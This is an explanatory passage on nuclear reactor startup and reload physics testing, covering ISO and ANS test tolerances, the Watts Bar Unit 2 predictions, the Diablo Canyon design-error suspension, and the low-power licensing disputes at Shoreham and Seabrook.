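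Small steps protect against this error. Students following a 2020 laboratory text from BME, a technical university in Budapest, add only a small fraction of the predicted amount of fuel after each projection. Operators also have to wait between steps. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, the neutron population usually takes one or two minutes to settle, and longer near criticality. A reading taken too early is too low, which again puts the projected critical point too far away.

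The inverse count plot uses only measured counts, so it works even if the design calculations are wrong. It gives the crew a separate forecast to compare with the engineers' advance prediction.

CASL, a research consortium that included the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), used its own software to simulate the startup of Watts Bar Unit 2 three months beforehand. CASL's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Startup Results* (2017) reports that the predictions came very close to the later measurements, and Godfrey, Collins and colleagues reported that they also agreed with predictions from the licensed design methods. CASL later improved the match by using newer software and the exact test conditions, but the original forecast is stronger evidence for the model because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the results.

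### Boron, temperature and control rods

Engineers express effects on the chain reaction as reactivity, (k − 1)/k, which is zero in a critical reactor. They usually measure it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths, so a reactor at k = 0.99 has a reactivity of about −1,010 pcm.

Two standards cover physics tests at pressurized water reactors after refueling. The US standard, ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, is the American Nuclear Society's *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024). The international standard, ISO 18077 (2022), draws on it. The owner of a new plant sets criteria for the first core in its own test program, though the American Nuclear Society (2011) recommended considering the US standard's good practices there too.

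ISO gives these typical tolerances as guidance:

| Measurement | Typical tolerance |
|---|---|
| Critical boron concentration | ±50 parts per million (ppm), or the equivalent of ±500 pcm |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient | ±4 pcm per °C |
| Worth of one control rod group | ±15% or ±100 pcm, whichever is greater |
| Worth of all measured groups together | ±10% |
| Neutron flux at matching places in the core | Highest and lowest within 10% |
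| Power of each measured fuel assembly | ±0.10 times the core average |
| Reactivity change from zero to full power | ±50 ppm, ±500 pcm or ±10% |

These figures are about twice the differences the industry normally sees between measurement and prediction. They do not come from a rigorous analysis of how large an error a plant could tolerate. A core that meets them has matched its predictions about as well as other cores usually do.

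The critical boron concentration is the concentration of boron in the water that keeps the reactor critical. The crew brings the water to operating temperature, withdraws nearly all the rods, and keeps the reactor critical without producing measurable heat. They then measure the boron and correct the result for any rods still partly inserted. The test shows whether the overall balance of fuel and neutron absorbers in the core is as expected.

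For example, suppose engineers predict 1,200 ppm and the crew measures 1,170. The tolerance equates 50 ppm with 500 pcm, or 10 pcm per ppm, so the 30 ppm difference is worth about 300 pcm. The core needs less absorber than predicted, so it is about 300 pcm less reactive than the model calculated. At 1,200 ppm, k would be about 0.997 instead of 1.

This result passes because the difference is 60 percent of the tolerance. In practice, engineers use the boron worth calculated for their own core. At 7 pcm per ppm, for example, the same 30 ppm would be worth 210 pcm. They also correct the prediction for any known bias before comparing it with the measurement, so that the bias does not use up the tolerance.

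The isothermal temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity per degree when the fuel and water are at the same temperature. To measure it, the crew warms or cools the water by a few degrees while a reactivity computer calculates reactivity from the neutron signal. If cooling the water by 3°C adds 15 pcm, the coefficient is −5 pcm per °C. A prediction of −7 would be within tolerance, but −10 would not.

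Warmer water damps the reaction, but dissolved boron weakens this effect because the water expands as it warms and carries some of the boron out of the core. The crew therefore measures the coefficient with nearly all the rods out, when the reactor needs the most boron and the coefficient is least negative.

Control rod worth is the reactivity that a group of rods removes when it goes from fully withdrawn to fully inserted. In the slowest method of measuring it, the crew dilutes the boron and inserts the rods in small steps to compensate, and engineers add up the reactivity of each step. In a rod swap, the crew measures only the strongest group this way. They then insert each of the other groups in turn and see how far they have to withdraw the strongest group to keep the reactor critical. In dynamic rod worth measurement, the crew drives a group in continuously, and a computer calculates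 its worth from the falling neutron signal.

The separate limit on the total can reveal an error even when every group is within its own limit. If five groups each have a predicted worth of 1,000 pcm and a measured worth of 880, each group passes at 12 percent low, but the total fails at the same percentage. Engineers divide these differences by the predicted worth, not the measured one, because the safety case for a refueled core uses the predictions.

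The crew measures rod worth before raising power, when the plant has the most margin to deal with a problem. ISO calls this the only opportunity to check rod worth against the safety analysis, because it cannot be inferred from other operating data.

### Maps of the core at power

Once the reactor makes enough power for the instruments inside the core to read reliably, the crew maps the neutron flux, the flow of neutrons through each region. Engineers use the map to calculate each fuel assembly's power as a multiple of the core average. An assembly predicted at 1.20 should measure between 1.10 and 1.30. A second limit applies to the root-mean-square difference between measured and predicted power across the core, which can reveal moderate errors spread over many assemblies.

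ISO calls for a first check of the power distribution by 30 percent power and a direct map of it before the plant passes 50 percent. Engineers look at all the maps together for trends before 80 percent, and the crew makes another map above 90 percent.

At low power, some plants use a flux symmetry test instead of a full map, comparing readings from places that should match because the core is symmetrical. The test can reveal a dropped rod or a misplaced fuel assembly. Because it compares measurements with each other rather than with a prediction, it could miss an error repeated at every matching place, such as the wrong type of fuel in all four quarters of the core. It also covers only the positions that have detectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANSI/ANS-19.6.1-2011* (2013). The test would detect a problem with an assembly elsewhere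 only if it affected neighboring readings.

Engineers can measure the whole change in reactivity between zero and full power only when the reactor is above 90 percent power. The core loses reactivity as it heats up and regains it when it cools after a shutdown, so the control rods have to overcome that gain.

Errors in rod worth and in the reactivity that returns after shutdown can add up. In an invented example, the rods are worth 6,000 pcm with the strongest one stuck out, and 2,500 pcm returns after shutdown, which leaves a margin of 3,500 pcm. If the rods are 10 percent weaker than predicted and the returning reactivity is 10 percent larger, the margin falls to 2,650 pcm, about a quarter less. Both errors are at the edge of their typical tolerances. The NRC therefore advises companies to write acceptance criteria that account for the uncertainties in their accident analyses.

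### What happens after a miss

In physics testing, an acceptance criterion is a limit taken directly from the safety analysis or the license's operating limits, which is a narrower meaning than the term has elsewhere in a startup program. It is usually one-sided, such as a minimum rod worth. A review criterion is based on the usual difference between measurement and prediction, and it is normally two-sided because an unexpected result in either direction may reveal an error. All the tolerances in ISO's list are review criteria. ISO leaves acceptance criteria to each plant because they depend on the plant's safety analysis.

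If engineers predict a total rod worth of 5,000 pcm and the safety analysis requires at least 4,300 pcm, a measured worth of 5,600 pcm fails the review criterion but meets the acceptance criterion, while 4,200 pcm fails both.

If a test result misses an acceptance criterion, the crew may continue testing at the same power level to gather information, but should not raise power until engineers resolve the problem. If a result misses a review criterion, the crew first checks the measurement and the test conditions. They then confirm the result by repeating the test, reanalyzing the data or using another method, and inform the core designers, who look for any effect on safety.

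It is less clear whether the plant should wait for this review before raising power. The main text of ISO's 2022 edition requires engineers to resolve a miss of either kind before the plant moves to the next plateau, but the appendix allows power ascension to continue after some missed review criteria. One way to reconcile the two is to count a documented finding of no safety concern as a resolution, even if nobody has found the cause.

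Engineers should also read the results together, since most real faults disturb more than one measurement. A low boron result, a strong rod group and a lopsided flux map might each fall just within tolerance, but together they would give good reason to suspect misplaced fuel.

The Tennessee Valley Authority used both acceptance criteria and review criteria at Watts Bar Unit 2, including in equipment tests before the reactor first went critical. Its *Initial Startup Report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) treats a missed acceptance criterion as a safety issue that may stop testing, and a missed review criterion as a sign of a possible measurement or design error.

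The pressurizer is the tank that controls coolant pressure, and one review criterion required an alarm to sound when the pipes that spray water into it cooled to about 530°F. Water leaking slightly past the valves kept the pipes too warm to trigger the alarm. Engineers used plant computer data to check that the temperature switches worked. Westinghouse, the reactor supplier, concluded that the spray system met its design requirements, and TVA accepted the result even though the alarm had not sounded.

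The instruments that show control rod position also failed an acceptance criterion. Each reading had to stay within 12 steps of the commanded position throughout the rod's travel of 231 steps, and readings for two groups of rods exceeded this limit. During the test, TVA revised the criterion to require only that each reading move consistently with the command. It justified the change with the supplier's experience and its own at Unit 1, and noted that adjusting the instruments could prevent unwanted alarms.

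The new wording is vaguer, like the criteria NRC staff had questioned in GE's test plan. TVA kept some numerical checks. The instruments passed a calibration to within 12 steps at selected positions, and the crew tested alarms for larger differences. But TVA's stated reasons for the change at Watts Bar were based mostly on experience with similar instruments, whereas Perry had used its measured pump flow in later safety analyses when it changed a limit.

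### Fewer tests after refueling

A plant repeats its physics tests after each refueling, and the industry has shortened them over the years. When the American Nuclear Society revised its 1997 standard, it stopped including in the minimum program a measurement of how much reactivity each ppm of boron controls.

In January 2005, the NRC approved a larger reduction, the Startup Test Activity Reduction (STAR) program, for plants designed by Combustion Engineering. According to the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007), participating plants can skip the rod worth and temperature coefficient measurements at zero power. They still measure critical boron and use it to adjust the predicted temperature coefficient.

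In return, the plant measures the coefficient between intermediate and full power, and checks its upper limit again after the equivalent of about 40 days at full power. Engineers may therefore discover that the adjusted prediction is wrong only after the plant has raised power. The program also sets conditions for core design, fuel manufacture, refueling and control rod lifetime. The condition on rod lifetime matters because engineers cannot tell from a map made with the rods withdrawn whether worn rods still absorb neutrons as they should.

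Westinghouse's *Reload Physics Test Program Optimization* describes two later alternatives. One measures rod worth before the reactor goes critical, using a refined form of the inverse count method, and adds an hour or less to the refueling schedule. The other, released in 2020, replaces the rod worth measurement with a statistical argument from past results. Westinghouse estimates that this saves six to eight hours compared with a typical test program. The NRC has not given the statistical method general approval, but Westinghouse expects that a typical US plant can adopt it through a 50.59 evaluation, in which the plant's operator determines whether a change needs NRC approval first.

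Westinghouse's *Alternate Rod Worth Verification (ARWV)* bases its case for shorter test programs on more than 400 startups and 3,000 measurements of rod groups in six countries. If predictions keep matching measurements, each further test is less likely to reveal anything. The tests also carry a small risk, because operators perform them rarely and under unusual conditions. Both points are reasonable, though Westinghouse has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the shorter programs.

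The strength of the record depends on what counts as an independent trial. If 3,000 independent measurements had found no serious error, one could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors was below about 1 in 1,000. But rod groups in the same core share a model and a fuel loading, so their results are not independent. If each of the 400 startups counted as one trial, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 130. A good record for the model cannot rule out a new mistake in assembling a particular core, which is a reason to keep the flux maps.

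The argument is weakest for a new core design, because the record doesn't cover it. Both standards assume that a core will operate within the range of experience at its own plant or similar ones. They call for a review of the test program after major changes in fuel enrichment, assembly design or absorbers, since the plant may need more tests. STAR applies only to cores that existing data describe well. Westinghouse used dynamic rod worth measurement for the first startups of its new AP1000 design and did not rely on the statistical argument. A good record in core physics also does not support other calculations about a plant, such as the flow model that failed at San Onofre.

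## Diablo Canyon's suspended license and the independent design check, 1981 to 1984

No startup test can show whether a plant would survive an earthquake, so engineers have to rely on calculations. These are of little use if they start from the wrong drawing, as they did at Diablo Canyon, a plant with two pressurized water reactors on the central California coast. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported the mistake six days after receiving a license to load fuel.

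### The wrong drawing

PG&E took the older licensing route and received its construction permit for Unit 1 in April 1968. In the late 1960s, its engineers and contractors designed the plant to withstand earthquakes. In the late 1970s, they repeated that work to account for a possible magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the nearby Hosgri fault.

On July 17, 1981, a licensing board, which holds hearings for the NRC, authorized a low-power license. The board also approved PG&E's quality assurance program, according to a later filing by the Joint Intervenors, a coalition of opponents in the case. Quality assurance covers a company's procedures for making sure that its engineers and contractors work from correct information and check each other's results. The five commissioners who head the NRC authorized the license on September 21, and the staff issued it the next day. The license allowed PG&E to load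 fuel and test the reactor at up to 5 percent of rated power.

PG&E told the NRC about the error on September 28. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983) explains that Unit 2 is a mirror image of Unit 1. Engineers had used a Unit 2 drawing to analyze how equipment, pipes and supports in Unit 1 would respond to an earthquake. The mistake affected the containment annulus, a ring-shaped space inside the containment building.

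Suppose the steel on the north side of such a ring would shake twice as hard as the steel on the south side. A pipe support on the north side would then need to carry twice the earthquake load of an otherwise identical one on the south. An engineer using a drawing with the two sides swapped would design each support for the other's load, making the northern support half as strong as necessary and the southern one twice as strong as necessary.

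An inspector could easily miss that a calculation for Unit 1 used a drawing of Unit 2. The drawing was correct for Unit 2, the arithmetic could be flawless, and the builders could install every support as specified. The NRC staff usually reviewed analyses after the applicant had finished them, and the licensing board could approve PG&E's procedures for handling drawings without tracing each drawing from one office to another.

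PG&E found the error while answering a special NRC request for information, according to the NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981). The company postponed fuel loading and began reanalyzing parts of the design, which revealed more errors. In October, The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* (1981) reported that PG&E engineers also appeared to have underestimated the weight of safety equipment held up by steel braces.

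### The suspension order

The Commission suspended the license on November 19, 1981, in order CLI-81-30. It said it would not have allowed the license in September if it had known about the errors. NRC inspectors had found that PG&E did not properly control the design information it exchanged with URS/John A. Blume & Associates, its earthquake engineering contractor. PG&E also seemed to have poor control over how its own departments shared Blume's results, and over its other contractors.

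To recover the license, PG&E had to pay for an independent check of all safety-related earthquake work that contractors had done before June 1978. The reviewers had to repeat a sample of the calculations and decide in advance how they would enlarge the sample if they found problems. PG&E also had to explain the basic cause of the errors and schedule any repairs. PG&E could not load fuel until the NRC was satisfied with the results.

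A staff letter sent the same day, the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), also required checks of other contractors' work and PG&E's own designs before the reactor could exceed 5 percent power.

Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the design check but dissented from the suspension. PG&E had not loaded any fuel and had promised in writing to wait for the staff's agreement. Roberts also pointed out that the license's operating limits would keep the reactor cold, because PG&E could not count equipment with a suspected design error as operable. He thought the NRC could rely on the promise or add a condition to the license.

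Roberts was probably right that the immediate danger was small. But the suspension made the terms for proceeding binding and public, which PG&E's promise alone did not. A license condition could have done the same.

### Who counted as independent

PG&E had already hired Robert L. Cloud and Associates, an engineering firm, to check the earthquake design. California's governor asked the NRC to halt the firm's audit in December 1981. The NRC investigated PG&E's comments on a draft of Cloud's report and the information PG&E had submitted about the program, and in February 1982 it cited PG&E for a material false statement. That month, Cloud disclosed that the project had grown to about 60 to 70 percent of the firm's recent billings.

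In March, the NRC approved Teledyne Engineering Services to manage what became the Independent Design Verification Program (IDVP). PG&E had proposed Teledyne, and the Joint Intervenors had objected. Cloud continued the earthquake review under Teledyne's management. R. F. Reedy, Inc. audited quality assurance, and Stone & Webster checked other parts of the design.

NRC Chairman Nunzio Palladino had set out the agency's criteria for independence in a letter to two congressmen. Competence was the most important factor. Reviewers also had to judge the work on technical merit alone and could not review activities they had taken part in. These criteria still allowed PG&E to choose and pay the reviewers.

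The NRC examined the reviewers' conflict-of-interest statements and interviewed staff. It found that a few had worked for Bechtel, the engineering company that joined PG&E's project in March 1982. Three people at Reedy had more recent or extensive ties, but NRC staff concluded that the three had no continuing financial interest.

The reviewers also had to record substantive telephone calls with PG&E and open important meetings to the NRC, the governor's representatives and the Joint Intervenors. In June 1983, the intervenors' lawyer complained about a meeting that NRC staff had not attended. The staff concluded that PG&E's project team might have presented its views improperly but had not influenced the reviewers.

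That conclusion is hard to verify because the staff had to rely on explanations from the people involved. The NRC had better evidence from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which it hired directly to make separate calculations for the annulus and selected pipes. Brookhaven's work raised further concerns, some of which PG&E and the IDVP were still resolving in mid-1983.

### How the sample grew

Cloud's engineers began with a sample of buildings, pipes and equipment. In June 1982, the Independent Design Verification Program's *Interim Technical Report* set out the additional checks and samples that the early results required.

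By then PG&E had begun a larger review of its own, with Bechtel's help, to recheck the earthquake design of every safety-related structure, system and component. The independent reviewers stopped trying to resolve each concern from their first sample and instead checked samples of PG&E's new work. This corrected more of the plant, but it meant the first sample never produced a final error rate for the original design.

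The reviewers had more success with their original plan for work unrelated to earthquakes. They examined three systems: auxiliary feedwater, control room ventilation and part of the electrical supply. Problems there led them to look for five kinds of error elsewhere. For example, they found that cables for backup circuits ran in the same bundle as the circuits they were supposed to back up. PG&E then checked all its safety-related circuits, and the reviewers sampled the results in four more systems.

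PG&E used a similar rule for rupture restraints, the steel frames that hold a high-pressure pipe in place if it breaks. It sorted the restraints into 30 groups by shape and examined the 25 to 40 percent of each group that looked most critical. If one needed a modification, PG&E would evaluate the rest of its group.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers opened a file for each concern, even before they knew whether it was valid. By June 30, 1983, they had opened 321:

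| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Finding: the plant exceeded a design criterion or operating limit | 25 |
| Concern combined with a finding | 47 |
| Observation: a lesser error or a departure from procedure | 137 |
| Neither a finding nor an observation | 108 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

The number of findings is a poor measure of how much was wrong. One concerned the stiffness that engineers had assumed for an alarm cabinet, and another covered the whole turbine building. A third was a missing inspection record from construction rather than a design error.

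Teledyne Engineering Services' *IDVP Final Report* (1983) lists physical modifications in response to 19 of the 25 findings. A single finding could require many changes. Workers strengthened or moved numerous pipe supports, braced cable trays and equipment cabinets, and modified the steel in the annulus and the upper structures of two other buildings.

Teledyne reported no substantial safety hazard that would remain once the plant met the criteria in its license application. This judgment concerned the corrected plant and does not show that the original plant would have survived the earthquake.

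### The dispute over quality assurance

Reedy's auditors examined ten organizations that had worked on the design. Five had no quality assurance manual or had not applied one to this work. Two others, including PG&E, had manuals that appeared to leave out some NRC requirements.

PG&E told the NRC that it had controlled the work as the rules of the time required but had not documented it to 1982 standards. It pointed out that the plant dated mostly from the late 1960s and early 1970s. The plant's age could explain missing records from the first years, because the NRC's predecessor did not adopt specific quality assurance requirements until June 1970, but it is a weaker defense of the Hosgri redesign in the late 1970s. NRC staff blamed PG&E's managers for not recognizing how much control that redesign needed.

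The Joint Intervenors and the governor wanted new hearings on both design and construction. PG&E and the NRC staff first opposed any new hearings, then conceded part of the argument, according to the NRC's appeal board, which reviewed licensing board decisions. In April 1983, the appeal board reopened the case on design. After fifteen days of hearings, it decided in March 1984 that PG&E's checks were sufficient. It added a condition on operating a cooling water system, as Palladino told Congressman Leon Panetta in a letter (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984).

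That August, the commissioners declined to review the decision. In the NRC's *Order* (1984), however, they had a reservation about the board's reasons for excluding one of the opponents' arguments, which concerned whether PG&E's quality assurance covered all equipment "important to safety".

The opponents had less success on construction. Stone & Webster had audited two construction contractors at PG&E's request and raised 29 concerns. Only one of these, a missing inspection record for pipes, became a finding, and later inspections of those pipes showed no problem. In October 1983 the appeal board refused to reopen the issue, and it gave its reasons in December (Cunningham, 1983, *Diablo Canyon*).

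The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the licenses on December 31, 1984, with opinions by judges Wilkey and Wald (1984). Wilkey, writing for the court, found that the NRC had acted lawfully in all but two minor respects, one of which was its refusal to hold a hearing on construction quality assurance. The full court later reheard the part of the case about earthquakes and emergency planning and ruled 5–4 for the NRC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds NRC on Diablo Canyon Plant* (1986).

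The critics also questioned the design check itself. In 1984, the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC for an independent audit that would examine, among other things, whether the verification programs' conclusions were reliable. By then the agency was also reviewing other allegations about the plant, and its *SER Supplement No. 22* covered those received by March 9, 1984.

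### Permission returns in smaller steps

In 1981, a single license had covered both fuel loading and low-power tests. In late 1982, the Commission approved a PG&E proposal to separate fuel loading from low-power operation, with full power as a third step. It later allowed tests of the hot plant as another step. The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) and the NRC's appeal board both listed the main orders:

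| Date | NRC decision |
|---|---|
| September 1981 | Licensed fuel loading and tests up to 5 percent power |
| November 1981 | Suspended the license |
| Later in 1983 | Allowed fuel loading and tests before criticality |
| Early 1984 | Allowed tests with the plant hot |
| Spring 1984 | Fully restored the low-power license |
| August 1984 | Completed its decision on the full-power license |

A licensing board had authorized a full-power license in August 1982, while the low-power license was still suspended. PG&E could not use that authorization until the Commission put it into effect in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1984).

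The smaller steps let NRC staff judge unfinished work by the hazard at each step. In August 1983, the reviewers had not finished checking the rupture restraints or whether jets from broken pipes could damage nearby equipment. The staff accepted the incomplete work for fuel loading only, which was reasonable because a cold reactor has no hot, high-pressure water to drive such a jet.

PG&E benefited most from finding the error before it loaded any fuel. Workers could strengthen the annulus without working near a radioactive core, and the NRC could spend nearly two years on the design check while the plant posed almost no nuclear hazard.

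But the 5 percent power limit did not help anyone find the error, and the startup tests would not have either. PG&E could have passed them all and run the plant for years without learning that its engineers had used the wrong drawing.

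## Low-power licenses at Shoreham and Seabrook, 1985 to 1990

A 5 percent license like the one PG&E lost and regained at Diablo Canyon also let a company start a reactor while state and local governments were still arguing over how to evacuate people living nearby. At Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, the reactor never got beyond low-power tests before its owner agreed to close it. Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, received a full-power license in 1990, after its operators had kept the reactor running past a written limit with NRC inspectors present.

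### What the 5 percent rule allows

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Congress and the NRC required an approved emergency plan for the surrounding area before a plant could run at full power. The plans cover public warnings, shelter and evacuation within about 10 miles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the state and local plans, and the NRC bases its decision partly on FEMA's findings.

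In 1982 the NRC made an exception for low power, in 10 CFR 50.47(d). Under the current text of *Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can license fuel loading and tests at up to 5 percent of rated thermal power before either agency has judged the offsite plans. It must still find that the company can protect people on the site, including through arrangements for outside medical help and training for outsiders who may come to assist. In the proposal behind the 1982 rule, NRC staff put a full-scale emergency exercise before operation above 5 percent. The end of low-power testing thus became a hold point for emergency planning as well.

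The risk argument for the exception is that an accident at 5 percent power would develop slowly and could release less radioactive material. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff relied on it in 1988, when they asked the commissioners to resolve a conflict between the rule and its official explanation. The rule mentioned no offsite planning for low power, but the explanation listed several offsite elements. The staff proposed keeping some of them but dropping the system for promptly warning the public, because even in the worst case they analyzed, people would have far more time than such a system was designed for. The final rule, in the NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading*, concentrated on accidents that could affect people on the site.

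This argument covers the danger of running at low power, but not whether a company should make a reactor radioactive when nobody knows if it will ever run at higher power.

### New York's objection at Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) owned Shoreham, a boiling water reactor plant. New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning for the plant, and LILCO could not get a full-power license without an approved emergency plan. Low-power tests did not require an approved plan under 50.47(d), and an NRC licensing board authorized them on June 14, 1985.

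Governor Mario Cuomo and the county asked the federal appeals court in Washington to block the license while it considered their challenge. They argued that the NRC's 1977 environmental impact statement had not covered the possibility that Shoreham would never run at full power. In that case, the tests would irradiate the reactor and expose workers to some radiation, and the public would get no electricity in return. They wanted the NRC to revise the statement and consider postponing the tests until the evacuation dispute was settled.

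In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to stay Shoreham's low-power license. They did not accept that a full-power license was unobtainable. On May 30, the Suffolk County executive had issued an order suggesting that the county might cooperate. A state court had since blocked the order, but the executive and the county legislature still disagreed, so nobody could predict how long the opposition would last. The judges also accepted the NRC's point that any plant granted a low-power license might still be refused a full-power one. The agency could not redo its environmental analysis every time the likelihood of refusal changed.

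The judges agreed that testing would cause an irreversible change, but denied that it would cause irreparable harm. To obtain a stay, the governor and county had to show an injury that was "both certain and great", and the judges thought the potential harms too unlikely. That reasoning applies better to an accidental release of radiation than to the irradiation of the core, which was certain to happen if the tests went ahead.

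The judges were also unpersuaded by LILCO's own claims of harm. The company said that a delay would prevent it from training staff and finding problems early, but the judges noted that these benefits mattered only if the plant later reached full power. LILCO had also hired test specialists and bought neutron sources before it had permission to use them, and the judges treated the resulting costs as a risk it had chosen to take. They found that the public interest did not strongly favor either side. LILCO could proceed because its opponents had the burden of proof, so the ruling is weak evidence that starting the reactor was worthwhile.

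The judges also cited the appeals court's 1984 ruling on Diablo Canyon, which held that a challenge to low-power testing could continue after the tests ended. But in March 1987 the same court held a challenge to Shoreham's low-power orders moot because LILCO had finished testing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The state and county, which had lost in 1985 partly because they could not show serious enough harm, therefore lost again without a ruling on whether the NRC should have revised the environmental statement.

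### A full-power license that LILCO never used

LILCO also needed an emergency exercise before it could get a full-power license. Suffolk County passed a law to prevent the exercise scheduled for February 13, 1986, and LILCO and the federal government sued. A court counted the enormous cost of rescheduling as irreparable harm to the company, according to a summary of the decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1986). A year earlier, the appeals court in Washington had given much less weight to the cost of delay to LILCO. The two cases concerned different delays, but they suggest that a company's losses can strengthen its case as it gets closer to operating.

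In November 1987, the NRC amended its rules for plants whose state or local governments refused to help plan for emergencies. A company could now rely on its own emergency plan if it had tried in good faith to win their cooperation and could show that the plan would protect the public. The NRC may presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency, but opponents can rebut that presumption.

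LILCO eventually received a full-power license, but it also agreed with New York State to close Shoreham. By then the reactor had produced only about as much heat as it would in a few days at full power. At 5 percent power, a reactor takes 20 days to produce as much heat as it would in one day at full power.

Even this brief operation left LILCO with a radioactive reactor to dismantle. In November 1990, the company asked to send some of the reactor's internal parts to a low-level waste site at Barnwell, South Carolina. The Shoreham-Wading River Central School District and Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy opposed the request in their *Comment on Proposed No Significant Hazards Consideration Determination*.

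These groups wanted to keep the option of running the plant, and they used an argument much like the one New York had made against starting it. They said the NRC was letting LILCO take Shoreham apart bit by bit before anyone had reviewed the alternatives, including full-power operation. The appeals court had rejected this claim in January 1990 because the groups had not shown that irreparable injury was imminent. James Watkins, the US energy secretary, had said his department would support an order to stop such work until LILCO had the NRC's permission. NRC staff replied that they would not let the plant "decommission itself" and would give the Barnwell shipment its own environmental review.

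### The missed limit at Seabrook

New Hampshire Yankee, which ran Seabrook for its owners, loaded fuel under a license that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued by the summer of 1988. The company received a low-power license on May 26, 1989, and the reactor first became critical on June 13. Company officials said at a public meeting transcribed by the NRC (1989) that, by June 22, operators had finished the low-power physics tests and had one other test left.

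This was the natural circulation test, in which operators stop the main coolant pumps. The operators ran the reactor at about 3 percent power to imitate the decay heat that would remain after a normal shutdown. The written procedure required them to trip the reactor if the water level in the pressurizer fell below 17 percent.

About seven minutes into the test, a valve that sends steam to the condenser stuck open. The escaping steam removed heat faster than the reactor produced it, so the coolant cooled and shrank. The pressurizer level, which had started at about 28 percent, began to fall. The table gives approximate times from the New Hampshire Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989):

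| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:19 | Operators stop the coolant pumps |
| 12:27 | The crew notices the falling pressurizer level |
| 12:29 | The level reaches 17 percent, and the shift supervisor does not order a trip |
| 12:31 | Operators find the open valve and close it; the level reaches its low point of 14.5 percent |
| 12:32 to 12:34 | NRC inspectors tell three company employees that the crew has missed the limit |
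| 12:36 | The supervisor orders a trip, with the level back at 21 percent |

The supervisor knew about the limit. As the level approached 17 percent, he told the test director that "your limit" was near and asked an operator to tell him when the level reached 15 percent. The state investigators concluded that he saw the limit as a guideline for when the data would stop being useful, and that he was concentrating on steadying the plant. Their evidence about his reasoning came mostly from a videotape and other people's accounts. They did not interview him and received only one answer from him.

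The test director and the startup manager knew that the limit was mandatory. They could not order a reactor trip, but they could end the test and recommend one. The test director passed on the inspectors' concern to the supervisor, who replied that he would take care of it. The director did not press him. The startup manager said he was trying to work out whether the supervisor had an overriding reason to keep the reactor running.

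Five managers were also in the control room, from the shift superintendent up to the vice president for nuclear production. All except the vice president had authority to order a trip. None had known about the 17 percent limit beforehand, and the assistant operations manager learned of it from the inspectors. NRC observers recalled that he then spoke to the supervisor before the trip, but company staff were sure that he had not, so it is unclear whether the inspectors' warnings influenced the trip. The company said the supervisor had acted because coolant pressure was rising toward a different limit.

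Everyone who assessed the event agreed that it had not endangered the public. The Office of the Attorney General also found no safety or operational concern in missing the limit, because Seabrook's full-power procedures called for a shutdown only below 5 percent. Hodges (1989), in *Activities for the Week of 6/27/89*, forwarded a company memo that described a more practical purpose for the limit.

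When the water level in the pressurizer falls to 17 percent, the plant automatically shuts off the pressurizer's heaters and the line that carries coolant out of the reactor system. The usual spray for lowering the pressurizer's pressure depends on the main coolant pumps, which were off for the test. Operators could instead spray in the water entering the reactor system, but the outgoing coolant normally warms that water, and spraying it cold could violate an operating limit on the temperature difference at the spray nozzle. Operators who let the level fall below 17 percent therefore risked losing control of the pressure. As the level recovered, pressure climbed to 2,310 psi, 30 psi below another trip limit, before the supervisor shut the reactor down.

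According to the company's engineers, staff knew before the test that the valve was not operational, because a request to test its movement at normal temperature and pressure was still open. The company acknowledged in slides published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that someone had nevertheless signed the prerequisite confirming that the steam valves were available. The startup program did not require anyone to check for open work requests before a test.

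### From the trip to full power

The company's managers met within ten minutes of the trip and began an evaluation. That afternoon they promised an NRC inspector that they would not restart the reactor without the agency's agreement. In calls that evening and the next morning, they described their progress and discussed a restart. After the calls, they thought the NRC was satisfied.

The NRC official on the calls had the opposite impression. The agency's inspection team wrote in its report that managers had seemed intent on fixing the equipment and resuming the test before examining why the crew broke the procedure. On June 23, the agency told the company's president that it was sending the inspection team. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter (CAL) 89-11*, the company committed to review the trip and finish the necessary corrections before restarting.

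This letter recorded an agreement rather than an order. The Office of the Attorney General pointed out that federal law did not prohibit New Hampshire Yankee from resuming low-power operation. The NRC was relying on a promise, as Commissioner Roberts had wanted it to do at Diablo Canyon.

In July, the company relieved the vice president of his duties, saying that he had made unauthorized statements about a restart. The state investigators found no sign that he had exceeded his authority at the time. They blamed both sides for the misunderstanding, because company managers had not made clear what they were doing and NRC officials had not said what they expected.

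The investigators and the company agreed on several causes. The crew had last practiced the test in a simulator in May 1986, and the test director had briefed them one at a time that morning instead of together. The company's manual also let operators depart from procedures in an emergency but did not make clear enough when this applied. The company tightened that wording, required full briefings and simulator training for complex tests, and reprimanded managers.

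The state investigators added a possible cause that neither the NRC nor the company had reported. Fifty-seven people were in the control room, many of them there to learn from the test. Some interviewees described an unspoken pressure to finish it successfully and a feeling that the crew was "on show". Others disagreed, and the investigators acknowledged that hindsight might have shaped these accounts.

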